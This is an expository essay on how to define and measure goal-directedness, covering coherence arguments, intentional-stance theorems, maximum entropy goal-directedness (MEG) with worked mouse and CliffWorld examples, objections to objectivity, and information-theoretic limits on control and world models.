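Some arguments about advanced AI start from the idea that a very intelligent system would not make choices that guarantee a worse result than it could have had. On these arguments, it would therefore act as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function, and so would pursue goals. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects to the last step because every possible policy maximises some utility function.

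His proof takes two lines. Choose any policy, and give each action a score of 1 if the policy would take it after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy then scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores less. (If a system could prolong its own existence by departing from the policy once, it might collect more points afterwards, so in that case the score has to stay at 0 after the first departure.)

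Shah gives the example of a robot that just twitches. A robot that wanted to twitch for as long as possible might guard its power supply, but this one doesn't. It still perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever its twitches lead to and 0 to everything else. A kitchen blender also maximises a utility function constructed this way. If having a goal only meant maximising some utility function, everything would have a goal, and we would learn nothing about a system by saying it has one.

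*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), which shares an author with *Agents and Devices*, proves a similar result about goals and beliefs together. The proof assumes a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is more than any real observer could learn, even with an unlimited range of tests. The theorist looks for an imaginary environment in which the system's behaviour would be optimal. This environment responds to the system's actions and registers a success at some steps, and the system's supposed goal is to cause at least one success. The environment doesn't have to resemble the real world, because it represents what the system believes as well as what it wants.

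Every system can be interpreted as pursuing some goal optimally. The easiest way is to assume that the system believes it is in an environment where it will fail whatever it does. All policies do equally badly there, so all of them are optimal. Even a stone can be interpreted this way, as having a goal that it believes is impossible.

We can't use such a reading to predict what the stone will do. We could also require that the system's actual behaviour be the *only* optimal behaviour for the goal and beliefs we assign to it. Anyone who knew the goal and beliefs could then deduce the behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the same researchers prove that a system has a reading like this if and only if it is deterministic.

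If a system is deterministic, a theorist can imagine an environment that offers some chance of success as long as the system does exactly what it actually does, but where any departure makes success permanently impossible. The system is then treated as if it believed it was in that environment. If a system is partly random, no environment makes its behaviour the single best policy. Suppose a commuter tosses a coin to decide between taking the bus and walking. If the bus would give her a 90% chance of success and walking 70%, the coin gives her 80%, so she would do better to take the bus. If the two chances are equal, the coin only ties with the bus.

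So "uniquely specified by a goal" means "not random", which has little to do with goals in the usual sense. A wind-up toy meets this criterion, but an antelope running for its life does not if its zigzags are partly random.

The result depends on letting the system have any policy, including ones that need a perfect memory. Decision theorists discuss an absent-minded driver who needs the second exit but cannot remember which junctions he has passed. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Turning off with probability 1/2 at each exit gives him a 1/4 chance of taking the second, which is the best a driver without memory can do. So among policies without memory, random behaviour can be the only optimal way to pursue a goal. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits like this may help to explain why some readings are better than others, but they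 have only begun to study them.

Requiring a system's supposed beliefs to develop sensibly over time doesn't rule out the silly readings for systems without such limits. If a reading fits at one step, an updated version of it fits at the next, as long as we update the beliefs as if the system had not yet succeeded. This condition is less strange than it looks. Suppose a woman has left a message at her brother's house and is 90% sure that he was in and heard it. If she makes one more call, she should ring his office, because a second call matters only if he was out. Someone who saw only that call might conclude that she thinks he is at work.

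Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, place a stricter consistency requirement on a system's internal states. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world.) We must be able to match each internal state to a set of beliefs so that the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires and the outputs are the best ones given those beliefs. This rules out some systems that look right only from the outside, but it requires knowing how the system works internally, which they admit is a strong assumption. A system can also meet the requirement when the beliefs we assign to it are completely wrong about the world.

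### What makes one reading better than another

McGregor and colleagues' theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot distinguish agents from non-agents. They think it casts doubt on whether anyone can tell the two apart by behaviour, as *Agents and Devices* tries to do. But Orseau and colleagues also rely on two weighted lists, one for agents and one for devices. They ask which list predicts the behaviour better, and the agents' list doesn't include goals like "twitch precisely like this". The theorem shows how much the result depends on what goes on the lists, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework offers no way to say which interpretations are more natural or useful.

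One reply to the triviality objection is therefore to restrict what counts as a goal. In the gridworld, only the balloons count. More generally, we could allow goals about how the world turns out and exclude goals about the system's own movements. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The twitching robot does not fit that description unless we count the twitches as the outcome.

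Restrictions can also exclude real goals. A night watchman on his rounds would look like a device on the balloon grid, because "patrol the walls" is not on the list of allowed goals. Restrictions can also rule out goals about a sequence of actions, like that of the man who wanted matching socks, or goals that depend on the past, like keeping a promise.

A short list can also give odd results when the true goal is missing from it. Suppose the triangle makes the same ten moves, but all four balloons are below and to the left of where it started, so every move takes it further from all of them. The formula in *Agents and Devices* still gives a probability of 0.78 that the triangle is an agent, because it allows for error rates so high that an agent that wants a balloon nearly always chooses wrongly. If we assume that agents choose wrongly at most half the time, the probability drops to 0.003.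 An observer might reasonably say that the triangle's goal is to avoid balloons, which the list does not include.

Another reply is to allow any goal but penalise complicated ones. The online post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* asks us to imagine sending someone a computer program that predicts the twitching robot. The program could print "twitch" over and over. It could also model the world, work out the consequences of every possible twitch and pick the one that maximises the robot's utility function, but this program would be much longer and predict no better. On this proposal, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as pursuing a goal.

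The length of a program depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed amount. For AlphaGo's network, that amount is probably negligible. For a thermostat, whose two descriptions differ by a few words, the choice of language could determine whether it counts as having goals.

Orseau and colleagues find a problem with a version of this penalty in which each extra bit in a description halves its weight. If every program counts as a device, then "plan how to reach the red balloon" is a device too, and it is longer than the corresponding agent description only by the length of the planner. The odds in favour of "agent" can then never exceed a fixed limit, however long we watch. They could also penalise devices for computing time. But agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, so almost anything may then look like an agent, and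 they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate. The short description "it wants to win at go" raises the same issue, since someone who uses it to predict the network still has to find good moves. Whether a borderline system counts as an agent therefore depends on the penalties chosen, though no reasonable choice would make the stone one.

The remaining reply is to accept that whether a system counts as having goals depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability, and the *Comment* says that a system seems goal-directed *to you* if treating it as pursuing a goal is your best way of predicting it. Shah replied that for many people without technical expertise, including some of his relatives, the best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and asked whether they should worry that it will take over the world.

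Shah's example of the laptop owner is less damaging to the definition than it first appears. "It hates me" may be the owner's best theory, but it is still a bad one, because it predicts little beyond the laptop crashing again. A technician who knows that the disk is full can predict when. An attribution of goals should therefore come with the alternatives that the observer compared it with and a record of how well it predicted. Once people agree on the alternatives and their weights, they can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. The example does show that attributing goals to a system can be warranted without being alarming. Someone defending the definition against Shah made the same point about mice, arguing that the definition is meant to explain why a mouse behaves like an agent and would fail if it implied that mice are dangerous.

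### A checklist, tried on the thermostat

Five questions recur in discussions of goal-directedness, particularly in AI safety. The thermostat does well on some and badly on others.

1. *Could someone state the goal without copying out the behaviour?* Yes. "Keep the house between 70°F and 74°F" is short, and anyone could have written it down before watching. The twitching robot fails here.

2. *Does the goal predict better than the mechanism does?* Not really. If the thermometer sticks at a low reading, only someone who knows the mechanism expects the heater to run on and on.

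3. *Does the system adapt when its surroundings change?* Up to a point. It copes with a cold night or an open window, but if someone puts a lamp next to the thermometer, it lets the house go cold.

4. *Does it act for the sake of distant results?* No, it responds only to the present temperature. AI safety researchers tend to emphasise this question because the plans that worry them most are long ones. Dennett has no such requirement, and on the behavioural account a short-range goal is still a goal.

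5. *How efficiently does it reach the outcome, given what it is able to do?* A thermostat connected to a heater too small for the house has the same claim to a goal as any other, because only a minimum of success is necessary. But if it often switched the heater off while the house was still cold, the goal would be a worse guide to its behaviour.

Calling the thermostat goal-directed is therefore harmless, as long as nobody expects it to detect the lamp. Most of the five questions have answers that are a matter of degree, and researchers have tried to quantify some of them. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, for example, measures how well a goal predicts a system's choices.

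## Measuring how strongly a system steers towards an outcome

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent. After enough trials, that probability could be close to one both for a mouse that runs to the cheese eight times out of ten and for a mouse that never misses. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a number that distinguishes the two mice. They also start from Dennett's idea that goals are worth attributing when they help with prediction, but they measure how much a goal helps. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is how much better we can predict a system's choices from a goal than by guessing at random.

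### Scoring a mouse

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which side it is on before moving left or right.

The observer starts with a *causal model*, a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects, along with the probability of each effect given its causes. This model has three variables. The side the cheese is on influences the mouse's move, and together they determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer then treats the move as a decision and proposes a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

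A utility function alone doesn't predict how a system will behave, because the system might pursue it well or badly. So for each average utility that the system could achieve, from the worst to the best, MEG uses the policy with the highest *entropy*, meaning the most random policy that achieves that average.

Suppose a café customer's utilities are again 10 for tea, 6 for coffee and 0 for nothing, and that her average utility is 8.4. She might order tea 84% of the time and otherwise nothing, or tea 60% of the time and otherwise coffee. But the average alone gives us no reason to rule out either coffee or nothing. The most random policy with the same average is roughly 69% tea, 25% coffee and 6% nothing. Predicting this policy requires the fewest assumptions, and under it, mistakes that lose more utility are rarer. The agents in *Agents and Devices*, by contrast, were equally likely to make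 any mistake.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason for choosing the most random policy. Suppose an adversary can pick the true probabilities from all those that fit the data, and we are penalized for giving a low probability to whatever happens. The prediction with the highest entropy then minimizes our expected penalty. They also explain why the entropy should include only the randomness of the system's choices, given what it knew when it made them. If the randomness of the results counted too, the model would predict that systems take risks just because the results are unpredictable.

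The score is

*MEG*(π, *U*) = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

- π is the system's actual policy, and *U* is the candidate utility function.
- *m* is one of the maximum entropy policies for *U*. "Max over *m*" means that we use whichever of them predicts the system best.
- *d* is the choice the system makes, and *s* is what it can observe when it makes it. So *m*(*d* | *s*) is the probability that *m* gives to that choice.
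- *n* is the number of options, so 1/*n* is the probability that a random guess gives to the choice.
- Σ adds up the results for all the system's decisions, and E takes the average over everything that might happen when the system follows π.

The logarithms are natural ones, so the score is in units called nats.

The mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The most random policy with this average also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side the cheese is on. This policy gives the mouse's move an average log probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, compared with log 0.5, or −0.69, for a random guess. The difference is 0.19 nats, and no other policy in the set predicts this mouse better.

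For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best prediction gives every move a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score is 0.69. The score rises slowly at first. A mouse that gets the cheese 60% of the time scores only 0.02, and one that gets it 90% of the time scores 0.37.

These numbers measure evidence. If eight of the first mouse's ten moves are towards the cheese, the goal-based prediction gives those moves a probability about 7 times as high as random guessing does. If all ten are, the ratio is 1,024.

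But the score only measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. A thermostat gets the highest possible score for every decision where only one heater setting keeps the house in range, even though a mechanical description predicts its behaviour equally well. So a high score doesn't show that we need goals to predict what a system does.

### The mouse that avoids cheese

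A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MEG includes levels of success worse than chance, and the lowest level predicts this mouse perfectly. A mouse that never reaches the cheese is not moving at random, just as someone who gets all fifty questions wrong in a true-or-false exam almost certainly knows the answers.

MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident. For anyone who dislikes it, they suggest putting a minus sign in front of the score when the system does worse than chance. The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025), which corrects for capability, also gives such behaviour negative scores. The sign matters for predicting what the mouse will do next, so an observer who uses the unsigned score should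 report separately whether the mouse does better or worse than chance.

### Three properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties that a measure of this kind should have.

The score stays the same if we multiply every utility by the same nonzero number or add a constant. It has to, because utilities only represent preferences. Some earlier methods for inferring goals from behaviour lack this property when given a utility function directly. With the perfect mouse, the average log of the predicted probability is −0.13 for utilities of +1 and −1, but −0.018 for +2 and −2, so the mouse would seem keener on the cheese only because we used bigger numbers. MEG avoids the problem by fitting the level of success separately for each utility function. The multiplier can be negative, which turns wanting cheese into wanting to avoid it, so the cheese-avoiding mouse still scores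 0.69.

The score is never below zero, because MEG's candidate predictions always include random guessing. It is never above the sum of log *n* over all the decisions, and a system reaches this maximum if its policy is uniquely best or uniquely worst for the utility function. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two directions and 13.9 for ten choices among four, so raw scores from problems of different sizes are not comparable.

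Finally, a system scores zero for any outcome it can't influence. If nothing the system does affects the utility, all policies achieve the same average, and the most random of them chooses every action with equal probability. Predicting the system's behaviour from that policy is no better than guessing. A football fan watching a match on television may badly want her team to win, but she scores zero. This is the right result on the behavioural account, because she isn't steering the match.

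### When nobody has a candidate

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is. For example, MacDermott and colleagues mention a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases, the observer chooses *target variables*, the features of the world that the goal might concern, and MEG is the highest score that any utility function over those variables achieves.

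If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three kinds of utility function to try, because the mouse might prefer getting the cheese, prefer missing it or be indifferent. With more variables there are infinitely many, so a computer has to search through them.

The search begins with a guess at the utility function and at how reliably the system pursues it. The algorithm works backwards from the last decision to find the value of each action, allowing for later mistakes, and uses these values to predict the system's policy. If the real system achieves a higher average utility than the predicted policy, the algorithm makes the predicted policy more reliable, and if it achieves a lower one, the algorithm makes the policy less reliable. It adjusts the utility function at the same time and repeats the process until the prediction stops improving. The search always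 approaches the right score when the utility function is known. Otherwise it can get stuck on a utility function that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so its result is only a lower limit on the true score.

### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A simulated walker starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but the squares between those corners are a cliff. At each step, there is a 30% chance that the wind also blows the walker up one square. The walker gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. They calculated one score for this reward and another for the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

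In the first experiment, the walker followed the best policy but made a random move with probability ε. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the score for the real reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the score for the best utility function fell from 26.1 to 2.9. At ε = 0.9, the scores were 0.008 and 0.091. Both scores approach zero when the walker moves almost at random, as they should.

The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is large. In the second experiment, a perfect policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8 for the real reward, so occasional random moves seem to have removed nearly all of the score. This is probably because the model assumes that disastrous mistakes are rare, while this walker is as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. To allow for these mistakes, the model has to treat the walker as unreliable everywhere. A low score for the right goal can therefore mean that the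 system's mistakes don't follow the pattern the model assumes.

The second experiment used only perfect policies but made the goal easier by extending it to two, three and then four squares.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the real reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score for the real reward falls as the task gets easier. The overall drop is large, but the score rises slightly at four squares, and they don't explain why. In the top row, the score in the last column is lower than the score for the real reward, which can happen when a search gets stuck.

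To see why an easy goal gives weaker evidence, imagine a mouse facing four doors. If there is food behind only one door and the mouse always picks it, it scores log 4, or 1.39. If there is food behind two doors and it always picks the first, the goal of getting food predicts each of them half the time, and the score drops to 0.69. If there is food behind all four, the score is zero. The mouse does equally well each time, but as more of its options lead to food, its success tells us less about whether it was trying. (A measure of optimisation power in bits works on a similar principle, but counts how few outcomes are as good as the one achieved.)

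The door example also explains the last column of the table. A mouse that always picks the first door still scores 1.39 for the goal of getting behind that particular door. Similarly, the walker's policy was optimal for reaching any of the four squares in the larger goal, but the walker always headed for the nearest part. A utility function that rewarded only the squares in that part therefore predicted the walker's behavior better than the real reward did, and got the highest score.

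### What the score depends on

One limit of the measure that MacDermott and colleagues discuss is that it requires *access to the environment*. A record of what the system did can stand in for its policy, but the observer also has to run other policies to see what they would have led to. For example, hours of film of a wild bird are not enough unless we can work out what would have happened if it had flown elsewhere.

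The calculation may also need too much computing power to be practical for systems with many possible situations. CliffWorld ran on an ordinary laptop, but it has only forty squares.

The *choice of variables* can raise or lower the score. For example, recording whether a mouse got any food can give a different score from recording how many grams it got. If the targets include the system's own actions, every system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, just as the twitching robot would. They therefore think scoring a language model for its own text would be uninformative, and MEG lets the observer leave the actions out. But if the system cares about something the observer didn't think to measure, the score may be misleadingly low, so they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence that there isn't one.

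MEG's most serious limit is that it measures prediction only in the situations that actually arise, so a score may not hold when conditions change. If the cheese is always on the right, a wind-up mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for getting cheese. If the cheese is then on each side half the time, the same mouse scores zero. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment.

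*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat alone isn't one either, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started to cool the house. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

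This definition gives only a yes or no, and MacDermott and colleagues object that it depends on which parts of the model someone labels as changeable mechanisms. The same mouse can be an agent in one version of the diagram and not in another. They suggest that calculating MEG under deliberately changed conditions might combine the strengths of both approaches, but leave this for later work. An observer could report a score for each disturbance tested.

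Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did something similar with a simpler measure, the share of moves that were optimal. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids, then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. The model's accuracy fell on larger grids and those with more walls, but this may reflect its ability rather than its goal.

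### Five awkward cases

Rajcic and Søgaard put the mouse into a series of situations meant to embarrass the measure.

In one of them there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at getting it, and a mouse that wanders at random can't be told apart from one pursuing cheese. They conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They reply that zero is also the highest score that any behaviour could get in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The behaviours are equal only in that they all score zero, which means that the goal doesn't help predict any of them.

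The mouse may still want cheese, but this objection does not refute the measure. The grid has no cheese in it, just as the cat's mousehole has no mouse, so we have to add some cheese to find out what the mouse wants.

In another case, a stone takes the mouse's place. The stone can't move, so random behaviour and the best behaviour are again the same. If the model gives the stone only one option, the maximum score is log 1, which is zero. If it gives the stone imaginary choices that have no effect, the score is also zero because the stone has no influence. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the measure may already deal with the stone.

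The rock in the pipe is a harder case for MEG. If a modeller treats the rock's size as a "decision" among ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock scores log 10, or 2.3, for stopping the water. If the pipe is equally likely to have any of ten widths, each blocked by a different size of rock, the score falls to zero. So MEG gives the rock a sensible score only if the modeller varies the pipe's width or doesn't treat the rock's size as a decision.

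The *black hole* mentioned earlier swallows the mouse whichever way it runs, so all policies achieve the same average utility. The proof of the theorem about outcomes that a system can't influence uses only this fact, so the most random policy is again to choose at random, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on how we draw the model, since the mouse's move might lead to different states that happen to have the same utility. On their view, the move would then influence the state, and the theorem might not apply. But all policies would still achieve the same average utility, so the score would still be zero.

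The objection about *how finely to describe a goal* is more damaging. As we saw, the mouse might be after this piece of cheese or any cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether it wants to eat the cheese now or keep it for later, and even whether legally owning it would be enough.

MEG can separate some of these candidates. If we put cheddar on one side and brie on the other, a mouse that always goes to the cheddar scores 0.69 for cheddar and zero for cheese in general, since it would have got cheese either way. Trials with brie on one side and nothing on the other can then show whether it also goes for brie.

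But we can't use the measure to decide how detailed a description should be. Adding detail to the target variables can never lower the highest score, because the old utility functions remain available alongside new ones. An observer who looks for the highest score will therefore tend to find goals that are too specific, as happened in CliffWorld. We could penalise complicated utility functions, but we would then have to decide how heavily. So the measure is useful for comparing candidates that somebody has proposed, but it can't establish which description is right.

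In the last case, *two mice* each smell the cheese and see the other's decision while making their own. If each decision influences the other, the arrows in the model form a loop, which MEG's causal models don't allow. If the mice are competing, a mouse that sees the other move away from the cheese also has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Kenton and colleagues note that models with several agents need ideas from game theory such as the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation needed to find one grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

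The loop is easy to remove. If the mice decide at the same moment, neither can react to the other's decision, and if they react a moment later, the model can include a separate variable for each moment. An observer can also score one mouse at a time by treating the other's policy as part of the environment. A bluff looks like avoidance if we consider only the first move. Over the whole chase, the assumption that the mouse wants cheese may predict the bluff well, provided that the bluff works on this opponent.

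However, the score then applies only to that opponent. If the second mouse learns to ignore bluffs, we have to measure again. If the first mouse misjudges its opponent, its score may fall even though it wants the cheese just as much. The measure still works for one mouse facing an opponent whose behavior stays the same, but it doesn't describe two mice that keep adapting to each other.

### Whether the score is objective

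From these cases and others, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On their view, a score measures only how well a system fits the model someone used to observe it. They add that anyone who follows Dennett has to give up objectivity anyway, because several interpretations of the same system can be equally valid if they all predict successfully.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame. The frame settles where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. For example, someone could say that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, and we can't rule this out from its behaviour without a further principle about which goals to take seriously.

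The mouse's score of 0.19 depends on the environment, the options and the utility function, but once we fix these, it is a fact about the mouse and not a matter of opinion. Speed depends on a frame of reference in the same way. A train's speed is 100 km/h relative to the track and zero relative to a seated passenger, and both are facts about the train.

The comparison with speed is limited, because physicists know how to convert a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues say they have no exact definition of a frame yet, and that it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible. They suggest predictive power might be one such principle. If it is, the choice isn't completely arbitrary, and we can rule out the rock's supposed wish to convince observers.

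Dennett thought his approach was compatible with objectivity. In *True Believers*, he describes two opposing views: that having a belief is like having a virus, and that it is like having style or talent, a matter of interpretation. His own position combines the two. In *The Intentional Stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. He argues that if they never thought of us as having beliefs and desires, they would miss patterns in our behaviour that are "perfectly objective", even though only someone who takes the intentional stance can describe them.

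Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no single number measures how goal-directed a system is independently of the goal and the situation. They also accept that measures like MEG can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. This leaves less disagreement than their conclusion suggests, because MEG's formula already requires the observer to specify a policy, an environment and a utility function or a set of targets, which the formula can't supply.

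## What intelligence and accurate belief add to steering

Whether a mouse gets the cheese depends on whether it wants cheese, where it believes the cheese is and how well it chooses its moves. MEG measures how well a goal predicts those moves. When the prediction is poor, we can't tell from the score whether the mouse has another goal, has a false belief or chooses its moves badly.

The philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Williams was asking whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but the example also shows how a false belief can make a system steer reliably towards something it doesn't want. If the cap is stuck, the man works it loose, and if someone has moved the tonic, he finds it. From many starting points, and despite many obstacles,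 he ends up drinking petrol. An observer who tried only obstacles of this kind might conclude that drinking petrol was his goal.

Decision theory represents the man's goal and beliefs separately, as utilities weighted by probabilities. Suppose his utilities are 10 for gin, 0 for nothing and −1,000 for petrol. If he thinks the bottle contains gin with probability *p*, and otherwise petrol, drinking is worth 10*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*). At 99.9% confidence that is about 9, so he drinks. If a whiff from the glass lowers his confidence to 95%, drinking is worth −40.5, so he pours it away, even though his utilities haven't changed.

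Skill here means how reliably an agent finds and carries out the action that is best according to its utilities and beliefs. It helps the agent only if those beliefs are accurate enough. If two men mistake petrol for something they want to drink, the one who drops half his glasses will drink petrol half as often as the one with steady hands.

So the outcome that a system reliably reaches is its goal only if the tests include situations in which the system knows the relevant facts. If the man reaches for a different bottle once someone has labelled the first one correctly, petrol wasn't his goal.

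### Ten bits of optimisation

Yudkowsky has proposed measuring what a system achieves by how few of the possible outcomes would have been as good by its own standards. We rank the possible outcomes from the system's point of view and count those at least as good as the one it got. Then

*optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)*

If a traveller wants the cheapest of 1,024 flights and finds it, she has reached the best 1 of 1,024 outcomes. That counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Finding the second cheapest flight would count as 9 bits, and finding the 512th cheapest would count as 1.

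An observer has to start with a ranking before calculating the bits. If the man's shelf holds 1,024 bottles and he ranks gin at the top and petrol at the bottom, getting the petrol scores zero bits, since every bottle is at least as good. For someone who wanted petrol most, the same bottle would score 10 bits. An observer therefore can't use the measure to find out what a system wants, only how well it did if it wanted a particular thing.

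Luck can also produce a high score. A traveller who picks one of the 1,024 flights at random scores about 1.4 bits on average, but once in 1,024 attempts she scores 10. An observer therefore needs her average over many attempts to tell skill from luck. The score also depends only on a flight's rank, so the cheapest flight scores one bit more than the second cheapest even if it saves her only a penny.

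An average of ten bits would be impressive, but the score doesn't separate skill from knowledge, because the traveller could achieve it by searching cleverly or by having a friend who knows the prices.

### What a goalkeeper can do with 0.28 bits

A result in control theory isolates the contribution of knowledge. It uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a result that is already certain. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare controllers that can observe a system before acting on it with controllers that act blindly. They prove that

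*reduction in uncertainty with observation ≤ largest reduction without it + information about the state*

Suppose penalty shots go left or right with equal probability, and a goalkeeper saves every shot if she dives to the correct side. If she can't read the shot, she saves half of them whichever way she dives, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether she will save a shot.

Now suppose that she reads the shot correctly 80% of the time. Once she has her reading, the remaining uncertainty about the shot's direction is

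*−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits*

The reading has therefore given her 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information. If she dives accordingly, she saves 80% of shots, and the uncertainty about a save also falls from 1 bit to 0.72. That reduction of 0.28 bits is the most the bound allows. She can't do better than 80% without a better reading, however much she wants to save the shot or however well she reasons.

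A bribed goalkeeper could dive away from her reading every time. She would save 20% of shots, and the uncertainty would again be 0.72 bits. The bound limits how predictable the result can be, whether or not the result is good. Touchette and Lloyd therefore call the ability to limit uncertainty a prerequisite of control rather than the whole of it.

Some ways of narrowing outcomes need no information. A brick wall across the goal stops every shot, a bowl brings a marble to the bottom wherever it starts, and a crowbar opens a lock whatever its combination. Information becomes necessary when the available actions only change which starting conditions lead to which outcomes, as a goalkeeper's choice of dive changes which shots go in. To open a lock with 1,024 equally likely combinations by entering the right one at the first attempt, a burglar needs 10 bits of information about the combination.

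The bound covers one observation followed by one action. A longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defers controllers with memory and learning to later work. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that others have since extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions.

### What an agent must know if it succeeds widely

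The goalkeeper also has to know that diving left stops a shot to the left. Knowledge of what actions lead to makes up a world model, and researchers have long suspected that no agent could do well without one. They usually cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem establishes only that some best regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. That response could be the same in every state, so the brick wall might qualify as such a regulator.

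Richens and Everitt prove a less ambiguous result about an agent that observes some facts and makes a decision. They change the environment in many ways, each time telling the agent what changed but giving it no chance to practise. If the agent still makes the best decision after every change, then its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its success.

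Decisions can reveal a model. Suppose an inspector has to say whether each lamp from a factory works, with equal credit for every right answer. We tell her that a saboteur has broken a certain fraction of the lamps at random. While the fraction is small, she answers "working". If she switches to "faulty" once it passes 37.5%, she is acting as though 20% of the other lamps were faulty anyway, since half of all the lamps would then be faulty (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5). The proof uses switching points like this one, found under many combinations of changes, to work out the probabilities.

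The model has to be causal because correlations are unreliable after a change. Suppose a faulty lamp normally triggers a warning light. If we turn on all the warning lights by hand and tell the inspector, she should ignore them. An inspector who had learned only that warning lights and faults go together would reject every lamp.

A year later, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. The agent has to achieve a sequence of subgoals, and sometimes can choose between two sequences. For example, a robot presses one of two buttons, then pushes a sticky door 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed the left button and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it pressed the right button and the door opens more than *k* times. If the robot presses right when *k* is below about 70 and left when *k* is higher, it is acting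 as though each push had about a 70% chance of working.

If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a given result, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices is wrong by at most

*√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

Here *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible chance of success. Each push counts as two subgoals and the button as one, so 100 pushes give *n* = 201. If the robot always achieves at least 90% of the best possible chance of success, the estimate for the door is within 5 percentage points of the truth with 100 pushes, and within 2.5 with 400.

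The theorems rest on different assumptions:

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The environment | The goal |
| What stays fixed | The utility function | The rules of the environment |
| What the agent does | Makes one decision, which doesn't affect the environment | Takes a series of actions, with at least two available |
| What the agent sees | Some of the facts, and a description of each change | The complete state of the environment |
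| What the environment is like | A finite set of possibilities; the variables include all common causes; the best decision depends on them | A finite set of states, each reachable from every other |
| How well the agent must do | Close to the best possible after every change to a single variable and every random mixture of such changes | At least 1 − δ of the best possible chance on every goal up to a given length, without acting at random |
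| What its choices reveal | The causes and probabilities of everything that affects its utility | How likely each action is to lead from one state to another |

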